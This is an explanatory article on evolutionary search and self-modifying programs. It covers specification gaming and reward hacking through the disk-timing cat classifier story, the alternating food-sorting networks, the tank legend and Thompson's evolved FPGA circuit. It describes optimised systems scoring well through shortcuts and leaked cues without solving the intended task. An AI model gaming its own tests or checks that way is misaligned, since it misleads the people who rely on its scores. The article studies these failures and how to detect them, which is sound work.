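# Self-modifying programs and the unintended solutions of evolutionary search

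## How evolutionary search and self-modifying programs work

Evolutionary search is a problem-solving method that imitates natural selection on a computer. It generates many possible solutions, called *candidates*, at random, scores each one, and builds the next batch from those that scored best. A candidate can be a program, a circuit or the body of a simulated creature. Engineers have used the method to fit curves, control industrial equipment, and design circuits and antennas, mostly where a good solution is easier to recognise than to construct.

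A self-modifying program changes its own parameters, structure, code or method of improvement. Some use evolutionary search, but many do not. Both techniques have produced results that technically passed a test in ways nobody intended, mostly because of how the techniques work.

### The evolutionary loop

Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, set out the procedure for evolving programs. The same loop serves for any other kind of candidate:

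1. Create a population of candidates at random.
2. Run every candidate and score it with the fitness function, the rule that turns measured behaviour into a number.
3. Pick parents by a partly random draw that favours high scorers.
4. Make new candidates from the parents, either by mutation (a random change to one candidate) or by crossover (mixing parts of two).
5. Go back to step 2 with the new candidates, until one is good enough or time runs out.
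6. Return the best candidate found so far.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a generation. Nearly all the candidates in the random starting population are useless, but some are slightly better than others, and that is enough for the loop to start working. Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 and report that runs usually last between ten and fifty generations, because the most productive search happens early. A run with 500 candidates and fifty generations scores 25,000 programs, and the designer may read only one of them.

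The most common method for step 3 in this field is tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and makes the one with the best score a parent. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny advantage wins a tournament as surely as a huge one. This keeps one candidate with a far better score from filling the next generation with its children, which would destroy the variety that the search depends on.

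### Bit strings and programs

In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is typically a string of bits that a fixed rule translates into a design. Mutation flips a few of the bits, and crossover might join the front of one string to the back of another. The designer decides in advance what the bits stand for, so the search can only choose settings for a design whose outline is already set.

Genetic programming evolves programs, usually in the form of trees. The expression max(x + x, x + 3y), for example, is a tree with "max" at the top and a branch for each of the two sums. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a branch of the copy with a branch from the other parent. If the parents are (x + y) + 3 and (y + 1) × (x/2), one possible child is (x/2) + 3. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one, or swaps a single operation for another that takes the same number of inputs. Traditionally,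 crossover produces about 90% of the children, mutation produces about 1%, and the rest are unchanged copies.

Every child program produced by blind cutting and joining has to run, but sooner or later one will divide by zero. The usual remedy is "protected" division, which returns 1 whenever the divisor is zero. Poli and colleagues point out that this gives programs an easy way to build the constant 1, because x divided by x now equals 1 for every x. But 5 divided by 0 also equals 1 in such a system. A candidate that relies on this false result gets the same credit as one that relies on true arithmetic, as long as their answers match the test.

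Designers usually evolve programs from a short list of operations suited to the problem, such as the four arithmetic operations or the movements of a robot, rather than from a full programming language. A candidate program can do only what those operations allow. For example, a formula built from plus, minus and x cannot delete a file, even if doing so would raise its score.

### Four levels of self-modification

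Self-modifying programs differ in how deeply they change themselves. At the shallowest level, a program adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside a fixed design. A spam filter does this when it updates the weight it gives each word. A program can also change its structure by adding, removing or reconnecting parts, as a neural network does when it grows new units while it learns.

A program may go further and rewrite its own code, which is an old and often routine technique. Programmers of early computers used it to save scarce memory, and the Linux kernel still patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on. The deepest change is to the method of improvement, the procedure by which the program finds changes and selects which to keep. Since the 1980s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has published systems that can alter their own learning algorithm,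 but an alteration survives only if it proves useful by a measure that the user supplies.

The levels are not sharply separated, because a program that looks up its rules in a table can change its behaviour as thoroughly by editing the table as by editing its instructions.

An ordinary evolved program reaches none of the four levels. Its code may change greatly over fifty generations, but the search makes those changes from outside, between runs. The program only runs and receives a score, and the search then either copies it and alters the copy or discards it. The standard search loop does not modify itself either, since its selection rule and fitness function stay the same from the first generation to the last.

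Some systems combine evolutionary search with self-modification. In autoconstructive evolution, a term coined by the computer scientist Lee Spector, programs build their own offspring. When a program finishes running, his system PushGP treats whatever code is left in a particular region of memory as that program's child. How children differ from their parents can then evolve too, which belongs to the deepest of the four levels. The experimenter still decides how to score the results.

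### Score and intention

Selection depends only on the score, so the designer's purpose matters only as far as the fitness function expresses it. Poli and colleagues note that the fitness function is often the only statement of the problem's requirements that the system receives. In practice, the score comes from an *evaluator*, which consists of the test data, the scoring code, the simulator or measuring instruments, and the machine on which they all run. A candidate that benefits from a quirk in any of these gets the same credit as one that solves the problem.

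Suppose an engineer wants a program that spots faulty parts on a production line. She collects 1,000 parts, ten of them faulty, and scores each candidate program by the percentage of parts it judges correctly. One candidate uses the sensor readings. It catches eight of the ten faults and wrongly rejects twenty sound parts, so it scores 97.8%. Another candidate ignores the sensors and labels every part sound. It scores 99%, so selection will favor it even though it never finds a fault.

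This is called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the designers wanted. It is also called reward hacking, a term from research on systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A program can do this without having a motive, as a program that consists of a single constant does. But if the engineer had wanted only to be right as often as possible, the constant answer would have been the better solution, and one that needs little computation. Deciding whether a surprising result is gaming or ingenuity therefore requires evidence, beyond the score, of what the designers wanted.

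Specification gaming differs from overfitting, in which a candidate fits peculiarities of the cases used for selection and then does worse on new ones. The standard check for overfitting is a held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in selection. This test would not catch the program that always answers "sound", because that program would score 99% again on another thousand parts with the same share of faults. The problem is what the engineer chose to measure, and new data of the same kind would not change that.

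She could change the measure, for example by counting each missed fault as fifty false alarms. The constant program would then receive a penalty of 500 and the program that reads the sensors a penalty of 120, so selection would favour the right one. This repair is easy once somebody has noticed the shortcut, but it is much harder to foresee every shortcut that some combination of operations might produce.

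### How fast a shortcut spreads

A shortcut can take over a population quickly, and a small model shows how. Suppose that one candidate in a population of 100 has a shortcut that outscores all the others. To fill each place in the next generation, the search draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. There is no mutation or crossover. A place goes to an ordinary candidate only if both draws are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. In general, if a fraction Q of the population lacks the shortcut, the expected fraction in the next generation is Q². Repeated squaring gives 0.99^(2^n) after n generations, so the share of candidates with the shortcut is

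1 − 0.99^(2^n).

| Generation | Share with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | 99% |

While the shortcut is rare, its share almost doubles each generation, because two candidates that have it seldom meet in the same tournament, where only one can win. The formula is a special case of one for tournaments of any size s, with s in place of the 2, which Goldberg and Deb derived in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991). They also estimated that a single best candidate fills a population of N in roughly (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s generations, or about 8.8 for 100 candidates and tournaments of two. Selection is stronger in larger tournaments. With seven candidates in each, the shortcut's share goes from 1% to about 97% in three generations.

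The formula doesn't include the size of the shortcut's advantage, because a tournament depends only on which score is higher. The size matters a great deal under the older method of proportionate selection, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Goldberg and Deb also solve that case, showing that the ratio of shortcut holders to everyone else grows each generation by the ratio of their scores. A shortcut that scores 50% higher than its rivals would need about 11 generations to reach half the population. If the constant program, which scores 99%, competed against 99 programs scoring 97.8%, it would need nearly 380 generations, compared with just over six in tournaments of two.

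These figures assume that every generation turns out exactly as expected, which is nearly true of a very large population in which 1% of candidates start with the shortcut. In a population of 100, only one candidate starts with it, and that candidate may not be drawn. The chance that it appears in none of the first 200 draws is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and the shortcut dies out at some point in roughly one run in five. Averaged over all runs, including those in which it has died out, the shortcut's share is about 14% after four generations, 54% after seven and 73% after nine.

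Rudolph warns in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* that a takeover time means little if the best candidate can go extinct. He analyses schemes that replace one candidate at a time. In one of them, the better of two drawn candidates overwrites a randomly chosen member of the population, and the best candidate disappears in almost half of all runs.

How much luck affects selection depends on how candidates are sampled. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) distinguishes tournaments with replacement, where every draw comes from the full population, from tournaments without replacement, where no candidate is drawn again until all the others have been drawn. Without replacement, and with tournaments of two, each candidate enters exactly two tournaments per generation. The candidate with the shortcut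 wins both, so in this simple model the shortcut can never die out. Many systems get similar protection by copying the best candidate unchanged into each new generation. Both methods protect shortcuts as well as good solutions.

Mutation and crossover, which the model leaves out, make little difference once a top score has become common. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) tracks real genetic programming runs with tournaments of seven. The share of top scorers rises rapidly towards 100% and then stays slightly below it, because breeding still produces an occasional low-scoring child. Of the populations the paper counts, 28% contained one low scorer and 18% contained two.

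The model cannot predict how often a usable shortcut will appear. That depends on the evaluator and on the operations available to the candidates, and only actual cases can give an idea of it. The model does explain why a designer may discover a shortcut late. The best score rises when a shortcut appears, just as it would after a real advance, and by the time anyone inspects the winner, the candidates that don't use the shortcut may be gone.

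In all of this, the search copies the candidate, which stays passive. A program that edits itself might also change the part of the system that awards the score or decides what to keep. The cases therefore start with searches that change a candidate from outside: the image classifier said to have timed the disk instead of analyzing the cat pictures, evolved circuits, simulated creatures, automatic program repairs, and code search driven by language models. Then come programs that help change themselves: self-copying programs in simulated computers; Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules; and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

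## The image classifier said to have timed the disk instead of looking at the cats

In the story, somebody evolves a program to pick out photographs of cats. The winning program scores well without using the pictures. It times how long the hard drive takes to deliver each file, which identifies the cat photos because they are all stored in one region of the disk. Engineers call this a side channel, meaning information that leaks through timing, power consumption or another physical effect instead of the intended input.

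The evidence that this happened is weak. If it did, it is an unusually pure case of specification gaming, because the program got the labels right without analyzing the images at all.

### Where the story comes from

The story traces back to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which includes a list of systems that met their stated goals in unwanted ways. One entry describes a genetic algorithm for image classification that evolved a timing attack and inferred the labels from where the images lay on a hard drive. Branwen doesn't name the experimenter, describe the set-up or mention cats. His only reference is a 2013 comment, number 6269114, on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Others credit the comment to Adam Ierymenko, a software developer.

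The same line appears in *A.I. gone wrong*, a thread on the forum of the programming humour site The Daily WTF. Both copies begin with the same grammatical error, "genetic algorithms for image classification evolves", so the thread is not independent evidence. Its participants were repeating someone else's text, probably from the public list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, maintains.

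The account is therefore second-hand. The version with cats probably goes back to the same comment, because two people are unlikely to have independently reported something as odd as an evolved image classifier that times a hard drive, but nothing confirms the link. Neither Branwen's entry nor the forum post comes with a paper, code or data, so nobody can rerun the experiment or examine the winning program, though one can still ask whether such a program is possible.

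### How a delay could reveal a label

A conventional hard drive keeps its data on spinning platters. To read a file, it moves an arm to the right track and waits for the right part of the platter to come round. On a drive that turns 7,200 times a minute, one turn takes 8.3 milliseconds, so the wait averages about 4 milliseconds. Moving the arm takes longer the further it has to go.

If an engineer copies a folder of cat photos and then a folder of other photos to a disk with plenty of free space, each folder will tend to occupy its own region. If the disk's arm also returns to the same place between photos, perhaps because the computer writes a line to a log file after each one, one folder will take longer to reach than the other, on average. If the arm stays where it is instead, the delay depends on the distance from the previous photo, and a long delay suggests only that the class has changed.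 A program could still use that, but it would have to store its last answer.

In this invented example, half of the photos show cats. Cat photos take 9 ms to read on average and other photos take 13 ms, and the times in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 ms. A program that answers "cat" whenever the read takes less than 11 ms is right 84% of the time without examining the pixels, because that threshold lies one standard deviation from each average and 84% of each curve falls on the correct side of it.

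It can do better by reading each photo several times and averaging. If the averages of the two groups differ by *d*, the standard deviation is σ, and the program takes *n* independent reads, its accuracy is

Φ(√n × d / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. With the invented figures this is simply Φ(√n), which gives 92% for two reads, 98% for four and 99.9% for nine.

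Reads from a real drive are unlikely to be independent, because a burst of other work will slow several in a row. If the correlation between any two reads of the same photo is 0.5, four reads give about 90% accuracy rather than 98%.

Selection could start with a much weaker signal. If the averages differed by only 0.4 ms, one read would give 54% accuracy. On 1,000 photos, that would still win about 96% of two-way tournaments against a candidate that guesses at random. Later mutations could then improve the threshold or add more reads.

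Real drives leak information through their delays. In 2026 the security company Kaspersky described work by Austrian researchers who plotted a drive's access delays over time and could tell with reasonable accuracy what other task the computer was running. The delays they used reflected how busy the drive was rather than where files were stored, so the work only partly supports the disk story.

### What the experiment would have had to allow

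Most evolved image classifiers could not do any of this. Usually the evaluator loads the picture, and the candidate receives the pixel values as numbers already in memory. If its only operations are arithmetic and comparison, it has nothing to time and no means of timing it. The story needs a different arrangement, in which

- the candidate triggers the read itself, or at least runs while the read is under way;
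- the candidate can sense time, through a clock or through something that serves as one, such as a loop that counts until the data arrives;
- the read really goes to the disk each time.

The first two conditions are easier to meet when the candidates are low-level code instead of formulas. In *Image classification by evolving bytecode*, Pike (2025) evolved such code to recognise handwritten digits from part of MNIST, a standard collection. The programs ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own instruction set. The initial program did no better than guessing, and random mutations improved its accuracy consistently over 50 generations, though not to the level of neural networks. The paper is a four-page abstract, and Mora, Esparcia-Alcázar and Cruz (2025), who edited the conference's *Late-Breaking Abstracts Volume*, present the contributions as ongoing research and initial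 results. Still, Pike's work makes it believable that mutation and selection can build an image classifier out of machine-like instructions, which is one part of the disk story. Whether such a classifier could work by timing the disk depends on the instructions. It could not do so on a virtual machine that has no clock and receives each digit as numbers in memory.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Operating systems keep copies of recently read files in memory, where a second read takes microseconds. An evolutionary run reads the same files over and over. A thousand photos of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes, which an ordinary computer in 2013 could easily hold in memory. After the first pass, a photo's location on the disk would no longer affect how long it took to read.

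The running time is another reason to doubt the story. A run of 500 candidates over fifty generations tests 25,000 programs. If each program reads 1,000 photos from the disk at an average of 11 ms per photo, the reads alone take 76 hours. An engineer who noticed this would have a good reason to load the photos into memory first, which would accidentally remove the side channel. The shortcut could then work only if the collection were too large for memory or the program bypassed the stored copies.

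So the story is possible, but it requires an unusual design, and the details that would show whether the experiment had it are missing. File size, rather than location on the disk, could also explain a difference in read times. If the cat photos came from a better camera and made larger files, they would take longer to read wherever they were stored.

### Checks that would expose the shortcut

The usual held-out test would probably miss it. If the engineer sets aside a random part of the collection for it, those photos lie in the same two regions of the disk as the rest, so the delay predicts their labels just as well. She would have to change how the files reach the program. With the invented figures for a single read, the results would look like this:

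| Check | Program that uses the picture | Program that times the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same collection held out | About as accurate as before | 84% |
| All files copied again in random order | Unchanged | 50% |
| All photos loaded into memory before the run | Unchanged | 50% |
| New photos, copied to the disk in random order | Perhaps slightly worse | 50% |
| Pixels scrambled, files left in place | 50% | 84% |

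The last check is the most direct, because no program that depends on the pictures can pass it. Loading the photos into memory is the easiest, and it also speeds up the run. Each check takes an afternoon at most, but nobody would think to scramble the pixels without first suspecting that the program is timing the disk.

No single check can separate the effect of a file's location on the disk from that of its size. Copying the files in random order comes closest. If the program still scored 84% afterwards, location could not be the cause, and file size would be the next thing to examine.

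### Labels that leaked through order and batches

In better documented cases, too, the way somebody handled the examples gives away the labels. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes neural networks that were supposed to evolve the ability to learn which items were edible and which were poisonous. The experimenters presented the two kinds in strict alternation, and networks evolved that switched between eating and not eating. They scored well while making little use of their sensory input. Presenting the items in random order removes the pattern, and a network that only alternates then falls to 50% accuracy.

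This is the result from evolutionary search most similar to the disk story. Selection favored networks that used information the experimenters had unintentionally included in how they presented the examples. This required much less from the evaluator than timing the disk would, because a network can alternate its answers by carrying one bit of information from one item to the next, without a clock or disk access.

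Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, made a similar mistake with photographs, and Branwen quotes his account. Dietterich was building a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens came in vials, in boxes sorted by class, and the students he hired photographed one box at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, where bubbles formed, and the bubbles differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly good. Then a saliency map, an image that marks which pixels influenced the answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised always randomising, even without knowing what the randomising protects against.

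Dietterich's students handled the classes one at a time, just as the engineer in the disk story copies one folder at a time. In both cases, a property of the batch identified the class. Dietterich used machine learning rather than evolution, but any method that keeps whatever predicts the labels can pick up such a property. Handling items from all the classes in random order would have protected both projects from the cue, even though nobody had thought of it.

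New data exposes some of these shortcuts. Gidi Shperber, who entered a competition to classify fish from photographs taken aboard fishing boats, reported that his first network solved the problem almost at once but then failed on the organisers' validation photos. In the training photos, the boat predicted the type of fish, and the validation photos did not share this accidental pattern. A random split of one collection would have left the pattern in both the training and test sets.

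### A timing signal with the wrong explanation

Classifiers can work from timing alone. In an attack called website fingerprinting, an attacker uses a page open in one browser tab to try to identify the site loading in another. Shusterman and colleagues built such an attack around the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all running programs share. Their program repeatedly swept through a block of data the size of the cache and recorded how quickly it did so. A site loading in another tab pushes some of that data out, which slows the next sweep. They took a measurement every 2 milliseconds for 15 seconds, or 7,500 per visit, and trained neural networks on the results. In Chrome on Linux, the attack identified the right site out of 100 in 91.4% of cases, compared with 1% for guessing.

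Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, showed that the cache was not the main source of the signal. They removed the memory sweeps, so the program only counted as fast as it could and recorded how far it got in each short interval. Accuracy rose to 96.6%, including in Safari, where it had been 72.6%.

Jack Cook's *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story* (2024) recounts how the group found the real cause by eliminating one explanation at a time. Fixing the processor's speed lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 94.2%, and keeping the two tabs on separate processor cores lowered it to 94.0%. The group then tested interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle a device or a task of the operating system. Linux lets users route some interrupts to a chosen core, and when the group routed these away from the counting program, accuracy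 fell to 88.2%. The remaining kinds have to run on every core, so the group recorded when each one started and stopped. Interrupts accounted for over 99% of the counting program's pauses of at least 100 nanoseconds.

The wrong explanation had led to a weak defence. Shusterman and colleagues had proposed disturbing the cache with extra activity, but in Cook's tests this reduced the accuracy of their attack only from 78.4% to 76.2%, while extra interrupts reduced it to 55.3%. When Cook and colleagues added randomness to the browser's timer, the counting attack's accuracy in Chrome on Linux dropped from 96.6% to 5.2%.

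The researchers wanted these classifiers to use a side channel, so the classifiers were not gaming anything, but the case is directly relevant to the disk story. Cook's lesson is that reliable predictions prove that a signal exists but not what causes it. If somebody had found that an evolved classifier worked without the pixels, they would have shown that the labels leaked. To attribute the leak to the position of the files, they would also have had to rule out file size, stored copies and the drive's own interrupts, one by one. Experts misidentified the cause in a published attack, even with thousands of recordings. The disk story is a single line in a list, with no sign that anybody tried to rule out the other causes.

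### The tank detector

The same forum thread contains a much more famous story, which one participant retells as fact. In a common version, the US Army wants a neural network that finds tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a forest with and without tanks, train the network on half the pictures, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly but fails on a new set. The network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, because all the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones.

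Branwen spent years looking for the source and concluded that this is an urban legend. The versions he collected disagree about the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the cameras were on the ground, in the air or in orbit. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under clouds; in others, it was the reverse. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attributed the network's mistake to the way two rolls of film had been developed. In some versions the network fails on held-out photos from the original collection, which suggests overfitting. In others it passes that test and fails only on pictures from elsewhere, which points to a bias in how the researchers took the photos. People tell the story to illustrate both faults, which have different remedies.

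People who retell the tank story usually cite a recent source, if they cite one at all, such as a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and the citations go back no further. The story probably began earlier, with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin wrote that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a tank-detecting network some fifty years before. He had objected that one picture came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. Branwen thinks the speaker was describing the work of Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford, who tested a recognition system on aerial photographs of tanks in 1962 and 1963. On this account, people who repeated Fredkin's question began to state it as fact. The Army had classified the project's final reports, so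 its researchers could not publish results that might have answered him. An early report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images.

The contradictions are good evidence that storytellers invented most of the details, but weaker evidence that no early tank detector ever made the mistake. Branwen argues that Fredkin would have heard if anybody had proved him right, but secrecy could have hidden a confirmation as easily as a denial. Branwen's link between Fredkin's meeting and Kanal's project is also an inference, though a reasonable one.

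A more recent story of this kind formed quickly. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the flaw when given an explanation of its decisions. By the following year, a writer had described the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

### Whether to teach from untrue stories

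Neil Fraser, who published a version of the tank story in 1998, wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. Branwen disagrees for several reasons. He thinks fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk. Nobody can learn from a legend how common or serious the fault is, and people who build tools for detecting biased data need real cases to test them on. The story also makes neural networks look like toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways, when the failures of modern systems can be much harder to notice or explain.

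Branwen also thinks the legend exaggerates the danger of biased data. He cites a comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros (2011), in which a car recogniser trained on one collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another. That is a serious loss, but the recogniser had still learned something about cars. Developers can also add the errors a system makes in regular use to its next round of training. He worries more about a badly chosen goal, because no amount of data corrects it and a better optimiser only pursues it more effectively.

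Dietterich knew the tank story, but that did not stop him from making what he called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)" with his insect classifier. This counts against the story's value as a warning. His case also shows that the danger is real, since he was an experienced researcher and his classifier looked good until he checked what it was using.

The disk story fits awkwardly into Branwen's case. He lists it among the examples he offers in place of the tank legend, most of which concern badly chosen goals. If the story is true, however, the goal was fine. The engineer wanted correct labels and rewarded them. The problem was how the files were arranged, which she could have fixed by shuffling them. The story is better sourced than the tank legend in one respect, since it can be traced to a particular comment instead of many conflicting versions. It still lacks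 a description of the experiment, and the cats seem to have been added later. A teacher who wants to warn students about examples handled in batches can instead use Dietterich's insects, which have a named witness, a known cause and a saliency map.

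## Two evolved circuits that relied on their surroundings

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip instead of a simulated one. The winning circuit needed very few parts, and some of them affected the output even though no wire connected them to it. A few years later Paul Layzell, who had worked with Thompson, tried to evolve oscillators on a board of transistors. Some of the high-scoring circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing their own oscillations. Both researchers published the set-up, the score and their tests of the winning circuits, which nobody did for the disk timer.

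### A tone discriminator without a clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip on which bits in memory determine what each logic cell computes and how the cells connect. His chip had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and the search configured a 10-by-10 corner of it. Each cell took 18 bits, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, one of about 10^542 possible strings. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

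The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks between one rise of the input and the next. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and he writes that many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions. The circuit's hundred cells react within a few nanoseconds, but the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to measure intervals up to five orders of magnitude longer than their own delays.

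The search was conventional. It started from 50 random strings, copied the best string unchanged into each new generation, and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per child.

To score a candidate, the equipment loaded its string into the chip and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, took one reading of the output per burst. Apart from a constant factor, which has no effect on rank, the score was

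| k₁ × (sum of readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of readings for 10 kHz) |,

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The score is high when the average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high output for either tone. In fact the best candidates swapped the two partway through the run.

The odd-looking constants corrected for an error in the integrator, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, by about 0.7% judging from the constants. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. When Thompson set both constants to 1, the error gave copying circuits a small score, and the search never progressed beyond them.

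He also shuffled the ten bursts into a new order for every test, so no circuit could score by alternating, as the food-sorting networks did. Between candidates, he reset the chip to clear anything the previous one had left behind.

The score had to reward very small improvements. In earlier attempts, the evaluator registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and the search failed.

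Testing one candidate with ten half-second bursts takes 5 seconds, so a generation of 50 takes 250 seconds, and 5,000 generations take 1.25 million seconds, or about fourteen and a half days. Thompson gives the total as two to three weeks, including some time for saving data. He was busy with another project while the equipment ran.

The best of the 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying the input. Around generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, but rare spikes persisted until around generation 4,100.

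A logic cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Digital designers can treat that output as a one or a zero only because they follow rules that give each cell time to settle. The search followed no such rules, so it could select for anything the transistors did between high and low, which is why the waveforms looked strange.

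### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first traced every path through the final circuit that could reach the output. About half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then had a program pick a cell at random, clamp its result to a constant 0 or 1, and test the circuit again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell, and otherwise left it clamped. Clamping some cells lowered the score too little for the test to detect, but these losses added up. To find those cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp, looking for stray spikes.

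Thompson puts the working circuit at 32 cells. In his diagram of it, a few cells are shaded grey because they have no connected path to the output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top left corner did little harm, causing occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right disrupted the circuit badly. Nothing used that cell's own result, though two active connections ran through it. Thompson suggested that the grey cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

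The circuit also depended on temperature. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the output held steady at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, so both tones were well outside the range in which it switched. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. Each change shifted the switching range. At 43 °C the output for the fast tone began to pulse briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5 °C the output for the slow tone began to pulse to 5 volts. The circuit had no time reference except the behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

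To test whether position mattered, he loaded the final population into a different block of 100 cells on the same chip. The former winner's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours at the same rate, the search had restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, its best member's score also fell, but another member was perfect.

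This is a form of overfitting to physical conditions instead of data. Testing with new bursts of tone on the same cells and at the same temperature would not have revealed the problem.

### What a later analysis explained

In a closer study of the circuit published in 1999, Thompson and Layzell found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and that the circuit responds correctly to the length of a single high pulse. Each pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The output reaches the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

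They then drew the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, which divided it into three parts. In the first two, a high input fixes the output of one gate after another, just as a 1 at either input of an OR gate fixes its output at 1. Every loop in these parts stops changing within 20 nanoseconds. The third part is a loop that stores the output, and it does not change during the pulse either. Nothing in the circuit changes for the rest of the pulse, which is thousands of times longer, yet the output afterwards depends on the pulse's length.

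Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a small detector out of two cells to catch any very brief signal still going round a loop, and it caught none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked, so the timing depended on some physical property of the FPGA that neither reproduced.

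Another clue came from earlier in the run. The first ancestor to respond to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. The two differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

In the final circuit, the first part starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation vary with the pulse's length. The other two parts turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in a simulation, where the delays on the connections from the first part to the others were crucial. The grey cells all lie on or next to those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.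 The seemingly mysterious influence of the grey cells is therefore a fine adjustment of these sensitive delays.

Thompson and Layzell could not establish what records the length of the pulse while the circuit is still. They ruled out several candidates, including circulating signals and self-heating of the chip. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm this.

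Circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. The analysis still showed that a fault developing slowly over days is very unlikely in this circuit, because every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back to the same state.

### What the retellings get wrong

Many people know the circuit from popular accounts, which writers on AI risk have repeated. Science Frontiers (1998) reported that Thompson had no idea how the device worked. That was reasonable at the time, but the 1999 analysis explained all but one physical effect, which was central to the circuit's timing.

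Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) called the apparently unnecessary parts essential to the circuit's correct performance. This is true of the cell at the bottom right, but the other grey cells that Thompson describes made only a small difference. In a more dramatic version of the story, the circuit has 37 gates and stops working if five of them, which are not connected to the rest in any way, lose power. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells. He held the cells at constant values and did not cut their power, and the unconnected cell with the largest effect had two working connections passing through it.

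*Creatures from primordial silicone*, a New Scientist article by Davidson, describes the task as one that "appeared impossible for a human designer". Thompson thinks only that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same problem, and he adds that such assertions are "always open to attack from genius designers". His paper reports no test of the evolved circuit against a human design.

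The circuit also worked away from the exact spot where it evolved, though less well. Moving it within the chip lowered its score by about 7%, and Thompson and Layzell reported degraded performance on a second chip of the same type.

### Scoring a circuit by its worst chip

Thompson called this tailoring to local conditions the outstanding problem of the method, and he proposed a remedy in his first paper. Each candidate would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and be scored on how well it did on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the controlled environment he later created, which he named the Evolvatron.

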